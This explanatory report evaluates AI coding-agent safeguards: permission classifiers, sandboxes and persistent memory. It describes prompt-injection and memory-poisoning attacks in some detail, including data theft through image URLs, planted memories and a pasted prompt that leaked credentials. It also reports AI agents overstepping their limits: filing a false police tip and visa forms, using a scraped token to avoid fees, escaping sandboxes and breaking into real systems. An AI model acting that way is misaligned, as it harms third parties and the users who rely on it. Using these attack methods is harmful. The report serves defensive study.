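The first stage would block about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second stage would release about 810 of those. Of the 52 actions that should have been blocked, the two stages together missed nine (17 percent), about five more than the first stage missed alone. The second stage can only release blocked actions, so it was bound to reduce false alarms and could not reduce misses. The small sample therefore casts doubt only on the size of the change, not its direction.

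The classifier missed nine of 52 overreaching actions, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 percent for the miss rate. The sample is large enough to show that the classifier misses a non-negligible minority of such actions, but too small to show whether it misses one in ten or one in four. Nine misses are also too few to show much about which kinds of action it handles worst.

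The 17 percent figure might also be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, and a system usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

Accepting more misses can still make sense. In the earlier example of a million actions, of which 100 are harmful at $2,000 each, the second stage lets through about ten more harmful actions, adding about $21,000 in losses. It also avoids about 81,000 false alarms, so it saves money overall if each false alarm costs more than about 26 cents. One retry by the agent may well cost less than that, but false alarms also count toward the limit of 20 blocks. At the 8.5 percent false-alarm rate of the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit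 after about 235 actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. With the second stage, the rate falls to 0.4 percent, and reaching the limit takes about 5,000 actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared record of the work, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

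According to the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Writing "you can force-push" does not lift the block, but naming the branch as well can, usually for that one action. This takes more work than clicking "approve", but it requires the user to know what they are permitting.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests of this kind. Its 128 requests were for work on servers and software releases. Each made the user's aim clear but left open which items it covered, how much damage could follow or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17 percent to the different workload and don't regard the two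 figures as contradictory. That seems right, since few people give an agent only ambiguous requests about servers.

Two details are more worrying than the headline figure. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files where a system records its state, which had much the same effect as the missing command. Auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the overreach on clean-up tasks, where this happened most. Letting edits through freely rests on the assumption that dangerous actions are commands, but many of these were edits.

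Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier blocked 29.7 percent of the harmful ones and 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. On these tasks, then, a block was no sign that an action was harmful, and a stricter classifier would mostly have blocked more harmful and harmless actions alike. Ji and colleagues published these results in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's rules and the model that runs it, so a repeat of the test might go better.

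### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. It needs approval to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for instance to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere. With Auto-review switched on, a separate Codex agent reviews these requests instead of the user. OpenAI says this changes only the reviewer, since the sandbox keeps the same limits.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. The extra information lets the reviewer check where a job number came from, but an attacker may have written some of it, a risk Anthropic chose to avoid.

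*Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, treats the right amount of context for the reviewer as an open question. A reviewer given too little context lacks facts it needs, but too much makes it slower, more expensive and easier to manipulate.

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 that went beyond the sandbox. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Three interruptions instead of 720 is a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues give a general figure of roughly 200-fold. Much of the convenience comes from the sandbox, because without it the reviewer would have had to judge all 10,000 actions.

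Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on actions that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1 percent of them. The remaining 0.9 percent is a false positive rate only if the users were right to approve. If people click through prompts as often as OpenAI suspects, the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of those actions.

OpenAI measured recall largely on invented cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Its reviewer refused 90.3 percent of the overreaching actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The resulting miss rate of about 10 percent is not directly comparable with the 17 percent for Anthropic's reviewer, because Anthropic collected its test cases from real sessions.

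The reviewer caught 99.3 percent of prompt injection attacks that run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload files. Its recall fell to 90.2 percent when the test also included attacks that delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let most of the missed attacks through because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That explanation may be right, but the higher figure excludes the attacks on which the reviewer did worse.

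OpenAI reports that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and it doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. The reviewer also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Such a model could word its request innocently, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

Codex interrupts the agent's work after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a refused action, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that type of block.

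### Anthropic's August 2026 comparison

The March tests compared auto mode's decisions with the correct ones. In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published comparisons with human approval and with a competitor. Anthropic ran or commissioned most of this work and did the rest jointly with Apollo Research.

In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode stopped 800 dangerous commands that the tester had approved, and the testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through. Auto mode alone caught 937, and using both would have caught 943, so with reviewers like these, adding a human prompt to the classifier adds almost no protection. However, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the comparison leaves out harmless ones, so it doesn't show how much harmless work each side would have blocked.

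Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, appeared without the user's explicit request in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

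These are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 20 in each mode contained serious unrequested harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Harmless sessions might be flagged more often in auto mode, for example because the agent works for longer. The bias could also run the other way. Comparing harm across all sessions would avoid this problem, but users would still have chosen their own mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for important systems.

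The joint pilot with Apollo Research lasted two weeks. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded, with advice on how to stop them. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether the destination for some code was public or private. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

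Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, but that result covers both the unseen attacks and the ones it had studied. If auto mode also began by missing 12 percent of the unseen attacks, the changes would have brought that to just under 8 percent. So most of the improvement probably carries over to new attacks of the same general kind. Anthropic points out that the 7 percent isn't an estimate for everyday use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. Apollo Research confirms in its own account that Anthropic acted on the recommendations, but gives no miss rates. Apollo sells its own monitoring product and hopes to run more such tests for AI companies.

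Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each with instructions hidden in material the agent would read. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or stolen data. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model, with and without a reviewer.

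| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts against each of the three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. Without it, only 0.09 percent succeeded, or about two of 2,160 attempts, so the zero is mainly evidence that the models themselves resisted these attacks. Far more attacks succeeded without auto-review, which reduced the number from 137 to 42. The table is therefore stronger evidence for OpenAI's reviewer than the headline comparison suggests, although the combination of model and reviewer was clearly safer in Claude Code.

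The test used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and it is unclear which company this favoured. Attacks built for one Claude model might transfer better to other Claude models than to GPT-5.6 Sol, but newer Claude models may also have learned to resist the attacks that worked on their predecessor. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the systems under test, as a determined attacker would. The test also had only 72 scenarios, so it could miss a type of attack that always worked if that type made up only 3 or 4 percent of what attackers might try.

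Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked protections built into both companies' browser products. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

### Compared with which reviewer?

Anthropic has changed what it compares auto mode with. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented the feature as a safer alternative to skipping permissions altogether. Even a classifier that misses 30 percent of overreach is a large improvement over no review at all. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with a typical user who clicks through prompts. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding 7*, a commentary from April, had already defended auto mode on similar grounds, arguing that many people were approving requests mostly without thinking and that this wasn't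 safe either.

Auto mode compares least favourably with a careful reviewer. In March Anthropic conceded that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request closely, and advised against using it to replace careful review of important systems. One reason is that the classifier's most common error is misjudging what the user agreed to, which only the user knows. A programmer who meant only the branches on their own computer can spot the mistake at once if they read the prompt. The August experiment could not measure this advantage, because the testers were judging commands that researchers had planted in projects that weren't the testers' own.

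When a company chooses a default, the average share of harmful actions that users catch matters more than the share the most careful users catch. Suppose one user in five is careful and catches 90 percent of harmful actions, while the rest catch 13.6 percent, like the paid testers. Together they catch about 29 percent. Moving everyone to a classifier would raise that to 83 percent. Careful users would be slightly worse off, but they could switch back to manual approval. The case for the default is strong unless careful reviewers are far more common than the evidence suggests.

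Comparing recall alone ignores how much more an agent may do when nobody has to watch it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests, though busier programmers may be more likely to adopt it. The testers missed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11 percent of the same ones, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many for the same number to get through. If auto mode misses 17 percent, as in the March test, the agent would have to attempt about five times as many. A modest rise in output would be far too small to do that, but leaving several agents to work through every night might be enough, particularly if people also give them access to more important systems because the reviewer seems reliable.

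Some users combine the approaches, keeping manual approval for a few actions they consider important. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who ban the most dangerous commands outright and let the classifier decide on the rest. One switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him, so that he can check what it sends.

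None of these baselines shows how auto mode would fare against an attacker who studies it. In March, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected that AI-based protections are inherently unpredictable and said he trusts fixed limits on files and network connections much more. In August, he accepted that automatic approval is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that 11 percent of the dangerous commands had still got through and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. Prompt injection worried him more than accidents. He gave the example of a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a second harmful package, as if that were a normal part of running the project's tests. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this attack.

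The security researcher Johann Rehberger found a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode with Opus 5, one of the models that had resisted all 720 attempts. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic closed the report on the grounds that auto mode is a best-effort convenience feature with no guarantees. The company held that a classifier can't be expected to catch a determined attack made up of steps that each look harmless, and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent within the operating system and controlling which network addresses it can reach.

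## Tools used without supervision, inside fixed limits

AI reviewers and users who answer confirmation prompts both judge an agent's actions one at a time, and both let some harmful ones through. A company can instead limit which files and network addresses the agent can reach, then let it work inside those limits without asking for approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the aim as capping the "blast radius", meaning the most damage the agent could do.

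A limit of this kind lowers L, the loss if an action is harmful, in the rule for asking, p × d × L > c. At the earlier figures of one harmful action in a thousand and 20 cents per interruption, a prompt pays for itself only when a harmful action would cost more than $1,000, even if the user catches one harmful action in five. If a sandbox limits the loss to $100, because the agent can spoil only one project folder and the user has a recent copy, a prompt saves two cents on average and costs twenty, so the agent should not ask. The expected loss from not asking also falls, from $2 per action to ten cents.

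Fixed limits also hold up against repeated attempts, which can wear down a model's judgement. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An agent that never holds a password can't leak it after any number of attempts, whether through an attack, a user's carelessness or the model's own mistake.

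### Three designs

Anthropic limits its agents differently in three products, largely because the products' users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is about to do.

The Claude chatbot runs code in a temporary container, a closed-off space on Anthropic's servers that disappears, with its files, when the session ends. The code can't touch the user's computer, so the main things at risk are Anthropic's own systems and the separation between customers. The user doesn't have to approve commands, but the agent can't work directly on the user's disk or keep its workspace for the next session.

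Programmers want Claude Code to change projects on their own machines. Its sandbox uses operating system features to restrict each command and every program the command starts. The agent can read files, but it can change them only inside the project folder, and it needs approval to connect to a network address. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced this sandbox, explains why both limits are needed. An agent with unrestricted network access could send the user's private login keys to an outsider, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. When a task needs something outside the limits, the agent asks the user, who has to understand the request to answer well.

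Claude Cowork does general office work, and most of its users can't be expected to read shell commands. Anthropic therefore runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access little beyond the folders the user shares, and the user's passwords stay outside it. The user can also make a shared folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions.

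| Design | What it costs the user | What a harmful action can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (Claude chatbot) | No direct access to the user's disk and no lasting workspace | The container, which disappears anyway |
| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Prompts at the boundary, which take technical knowledge to answer | The project folder, and anything outside it that the user approves |
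| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | A slower start, and work confined to shared folders | The shared folders, and any services the user connects |

In Anthropic's internal use, the Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent. A task that once brought 50 prompts would bring eight. Those eight may get a little more attention, but Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The greater benefit is probably that the sandbox limits the damage the other 42 actions can do. The 84 percent figure measures interruptions, not harm, and it comes from Anthropic's staff, whose work may fit inside a sandbox better than other people's.

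### An address that had to stay open

Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to use the model that runs there. An outside report to the company showed how an attacker could use this access to steal files. The attacker plants a file in the user's shared folder. The file contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude follows the instructions, reads other files in the folder and uploads them to the attacker's account. The software guarding the network let the files through because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's address was on the approved list.

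Anthropic had thought of the list as the places its agent was allowed to contact. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address, which in this case included storing files in a stranger's account. Many ordinary approvals have the same problem. A user who approves a webmail site so the agent can read messages may also have let it email anyone.

Anthropic added another check, inside the virtual machine, that passes only requests carrying the credential issued to that session, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic could do this because it runs both the agent and the service. A company that approves somebody else's website may have no similar way to tell its own account's traffic from an attacker's.

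An agent can also leak a secret by writing it into the address of a link it opens. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *web fetch tool*, which developers can build into their own products, Claude may open only links that the user supplied or that came from earlier searches and pages, and can't compose its own. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and suggests turning the tool off where a leak would matter.

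Limits also have to be in force before anything runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that took effect before Claude Code displayed the prompt asking whether the user trusted a folder. In the simplest, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, and those settings could make it run a command. A programmer who opened a stranger's project just to review it would have run the stranger's command before seeing the prompt. Claude Code now doesn't act on such settings until the user has answered the prompt.

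Anthropic observes that in all these products the standard isolation software held, while the parts Anthropic had built around it failed. This is a reason to trust virtual machines in general and to be more careful about any particular company's list of exceptions.

### When the user pastes in the attack

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The employee ran it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step had the agent read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. The agent sent the details in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt.

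This is persuasion, because the employee gave the harmful order. A reviewer such as auto mode compares an action with what the user asked for, and here the user asked for the harmful action. The employee didn't want to hand over the login details, but a check on intent can rely only on the user's words, and nothing in the message showed that. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script. A confirmation prompt probably wouldn't have helped much either, since someone who trusts the sender enough to paste the instructions is likely to approve them too.

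A reviewer could apply a fixed rule against sending login details to strangers, whatever the user wrote. A sandbox can enforce that rule more reliably by blocking the address and keeping the login details out of the agent's reach.

The 24 out of 25 figure measures only how dependably the agent followed this one prompt. The risk also depends on how many employees would fall for the email.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks unfamiliar addresses but lets the user allow new ones, and a user who has been deceived may well do so. A limit is dependable against persuasion only if the persuaded person can't remove it alone, for example because a company's administrators control the list of allowed addresses. The first version of Cowork was stricter still, with no component that could grant an exception.

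After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt that had worked in the company's chat system to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read those messages. A prompt used in an attack by persuasion could therefore have hijacked an agent, so staff added a marker to the discussion that would show if an agent picked it up.

### Connections that reopen the limits

A virtual machine contains an agent only until the user connects it to other services. A connector is a program that lets an agent use something like a mailbox or a company database, and anything the agent does there takes effect outside the sandbox. The bill-paying assistant's whole job is to act outside the sandbox, so even a perfect sandbox around the customer's files would not stop a payment to the wrong account.

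Connectors also bring in text that nobody has checked. A connector to a code-sharing site may contain no malicious software and still deliver a document with planted instructions to the model. If a connector runs on someone else's servers, its owner can change how it behaves after the user has approved it. Anthropic inspects what connectors return as it arrives, because the log of a successful theft shows only an authorised request and there may be nothing to find afterwards. This inspection slows the agent and misses some attacks.

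Companies can reduce the damage by giving agents narrower powers. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't corrupt the records. Anthropic says that in the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's login for the code-sharing site. A separate program holds the login and checks, among other things, that the agent sends changes only to the branch chosen for the task. That rule would presumably have stopped the agent in the earlier example from deleting its colleagues' branches, without a reviewer having to work out what the programmer meant by "clean up".

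Isolation also makes monitoring harder for a company's security staff. Many companies run software on employees' computers that checks other programs for suspicious behaviour. Security teams that evaluated Cowork found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which looks from outside like a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of the agent's activity afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A company using Cowork therefore gets stronger prevention but weaker detection. That may be a bad trade if the company is mainly worried about leaks through a connector, which the virtual machine doesn't prevent.

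### Unintended actions on real websites

An agent with free use of the web can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts a set of such cases into four kinds:

- Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
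- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It landed on a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police a made-up report of seeing someone near the scene. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered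 the tip on September 28, which was 72 days after the model sent it.

Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, according to a New York Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one was filed in May and 19 in August, and that none had been processed when they were discovered. The three-month gap suggests that nobody had noticed the first. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agents used the live site after practice environments failed to load.

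That fits "persistence", the cause Anthropic gives for most of its cases. When Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Bot Mutiny reports another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The police tip seems different, because no obstacle stood in the way and Anthropic thinks the model was merely producing example content.

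Both causes are reasons to prefer fixed limits to written instructions. A list of forbidden actions still allows anything its writers didn't think of, and a persistent agent may find it. A technical block on submitting forms would have stopped the police tip and the visa applications. It would probably not have stopped Claude from fetching data with somebody else's token, and preventing that requires limiting the addresses Claude can reach. Anthropic chose a broader limit, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all of these cases in tests, but that is weak evidence that they would block new ones.

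Limits on files mostly protect the user, while the police department and the visa office depended on limits to what the agent could do on the network.

More serious incidents followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in separate tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people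 and organisations. These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The model didn't have to break a working sandbox to get online in any of these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in recent internal tests run inside the company's sandbox tools, no model broke through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach, though models did make use of sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic also mentions Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task on other occasions. On this record, though, people leave something open more often than a model forces its way out.

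### Whether limits take away what people pay for

Strictly limiting what an agent can reach reduces both the harm and the useful work it can do. Users may respond by choosing a product with looser limits or switching the limits off. The use of bypass mode and full access, described earlier, lends this concern some support.

Anthropic has loosened its own limits too. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and when the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only the code the agent runs inside it, a change it considers minor for security. It also moved locally installed connectors out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the user's computer. It now treats those connectors like any other software the user installs. Anthropic's own developers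 routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

But most of the evidence about what users switch off concerns prompts, and a sandbox removes prompts. In OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, about 93 percent stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. For those actions, the limit cost the user nothing and made the agent faster than one that asks. It also comes close to selective friction, since a thief has to get the data out, while most honest coding work can stay inside. (An attacker who only wants to destroy the project folder is not much hindered.)

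If the limit had allowed no exceptions, Codex could not have taken any of the remaining actions, though OpenAI's AI reviewer approved nearly all of them. Few programmers would tolerate such a strict limit, so coding agents need some way to grant exceptions, and each exception again depends on somebody's judgement.

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem willing to supervise, as long as they don't have to do it at every step. A sandbox suits that way of working, and it can block an upload that a person watching for trouble may not notice until it has finished.

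The objection is strongest for assistants whose work lies outside any sandbox. A bill-paying assistant cannot do its job inside a folder, so its limits have to apply to the payments themselves. For instance, it might pay only suppliers the customer has paid before, up to a monthly total that also guards against the split payments described earlier. A customer with regular bills would rarely run into these limits, but one who has just changed electricity supplier would have to approve the new account at the time when a fake bill is hardest to recognise.

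## Memory that lasts across conversations

A rule that an assistant may pay only known suppliers depends on a record of those suppliers. If the record is stored in the assistant's memory and an incoming email can change it, an attacker can insert a false account number so that the supplier's next payment goes to the attacker.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the software around it stores text about the user and adds some of it to the model's input in later conversations.

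The simplest form of memory is a list of saved notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT got this feature in April 2024 and saved a note when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Users don't have to repeat what is in the notes, but the notes go out of date.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that reads past chats and decides what to keep, so the user no longer has to ask it to remember things. In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. With memory, ChatGPT recommends a part that fits the camera and flashes the photographer already owns, instead of giving a general checklist and leaving the photographer to check compatibility. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's internal results for the 2026 version, in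 which recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent in a year and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent.

Coding agents often rely on instruction files instead. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md each time it starts, so a programmer doesn't have to explain the project's rules again. Anthropic points out that shared folders and the saved working state of scheduled agents also carry text from one session to the next.

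Some of this text comes from people other than the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may draw on, and a mailbox contains a lot of text that other people wrote.

### Stealing what the assistant knows

An intruder who gets into someone's ChatGPT account can ask the assistant what it remembers. An attacker can also extract memories without access to the account, because a prompt injection can expose anything the model reads before it answers.

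Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, a 2025 post on his security blog, Embrace the Red. He found that ChatGPT placed recent chat history in the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before the conversation. A malicious PDF led ChatGPT to display an image whose web address contained that history. Loading the image sent the history to a storage account Rehberger controlled, on a Microsoft domain that OpenAI's link checker treated as safe. Without memory, the same trick would have exposed only the current conversation. Rehberger had reported the gap in the link checker in October 2024, but when he published the post, OpenAI had not told him whether it had fixed the gap.

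### Planting an instruction that stays

An attacker who steals data from a conversation can do so only until it ends, unless the attacker can also write to the assistant's memory. In May 2024, soon after ChatGPT began saving memories, Rehberger showed in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* that a shared document or an uploaded image could make it save false memories, dozens at a time, or delete all the real ones. Web pages were harder to use because ChatGPT at first would not save anything while browsing, though it sometimes did when the page asked for a picture and a memory together. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue", not a security vulnerability.

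Rehberger then combined the planted memory with a way to send data to an attacker. In Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a single visit to a malicious page left a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app add an invisible image to its replies, in that chat and in later ones. Each image request carried the user's messages to the attacker. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked this method of sending data out of the Mac app, but untrusted pages could still write memories.

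OpenAI also had a separate model, SearchGPT, do the browsing, with no access to the user's memories. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (November 2025) describes how the security company got around this by leaving instructions in the comments under a blog post. When a user asked for a summary of the post, SearchGPT followed the instructions and ended its summary with further ones. ChatGPT treated those as part of its own side of the conversation and saved a memory telling it to leak private data in every reply. It leaked the data through links to the search engine Bing, one for each letter of the alphabet, which the link checker always allowed.

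Tenable showed the memory attack on GPT-4o, an older model, though several of its other demonstrations also worked on GPT-5. Tenable sent details of the memory flaw in December 2024. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws, but Tenable's advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, lists the memory flaw as unpatched.

By the time Radware, another security company, tried to attack ChatGPT, OpenAI had better separated memory from other features. A chat that had used a connector, such as the one for Gmail, could no longer use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that got around both rules. A shared file planted a memory telling ChatGPT to begin by reading a particular email in the user's inbox and following its instructions. This worked because ChatGPT could still use a connector after reading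 memory, and the attacker's addresses were in the email rather than in memory. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

All of these reports describe demonstrations rather than attacks on real users, so they don't show that such attacks were common. Both Tenable and Radware also sell security products. Still, blocking the known ways to send data out left memory open to tampering, so planted memories became dangerous again each time someone found a new way to get data out.

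### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence of real use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant something in an assistant's memory. All 31 were legitimate businesses, in fields including health, finance and law.

Most major assistants accept links that fill in a prompt for the user. Some companies put such links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one filled in a prompt that asked the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Some prompts inserted whole paragraphs of advertising. Free software generates the buttons, so adding one to a website takes little more than installing a plugin.

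Microsoft counted attempts to change assistants' memories but did not measure how many succeeded. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The worst consequences it describes, such as a small business ruined by biased investment advice, are hypothetical.

Even so, the finding makes it harder to assume that memory attacks are rare. Stealing someone's files is a crime, but a marketing department may see asking an assistant to favour its website as ordinary promotion. The user would also have trouble noticing a biased recommendation, since it looks much like an honest one.

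### How often planted memories work

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) separately measured each step of an attack that plants a false memory: whether the assistant saves it, whether the software retrieves it in a later conversation, and whether the model then acts on it. They used an automated search to refine the wording of the attack, then hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They tested six models on 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory.

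The table shows four of the models, each deciding for itself what to save.

| Model | Saved false preferences or beliefs | Saved memories meant to change an agent's actions | Acted on such a memory in a related agent task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

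Claude did better mostly because it refused to save the planted memory. Once a planted memory had been saved and came up in a related task, Claude acted on it more than half the time. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues gave it a setup like Claude's, so part of the difference between the models came from the products built around them.

Retrieval software found the planted memory in 90 to 98 percent of later conversations on a related subject, but in only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. In related conversations, the whole attack chain succeeded 41 to 74 percent of the time when the goal was to change what the assistant said, and 3 to 66 percent when it was to change an agent's actions. A false note about a supplier may therefore sit unused through months of chats about recipes, then be retrieved when the user asks about that supplier's bill.

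These rates are for a practised attacker. A cruder attack, disguised as a user review, got DeepSeek to save the false preference or belief 79 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 4.2 percent of the time, and Claude never. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. Because they chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, this test shows that the results carry over to real products but doesn't measure how often attacks in general would succeed.

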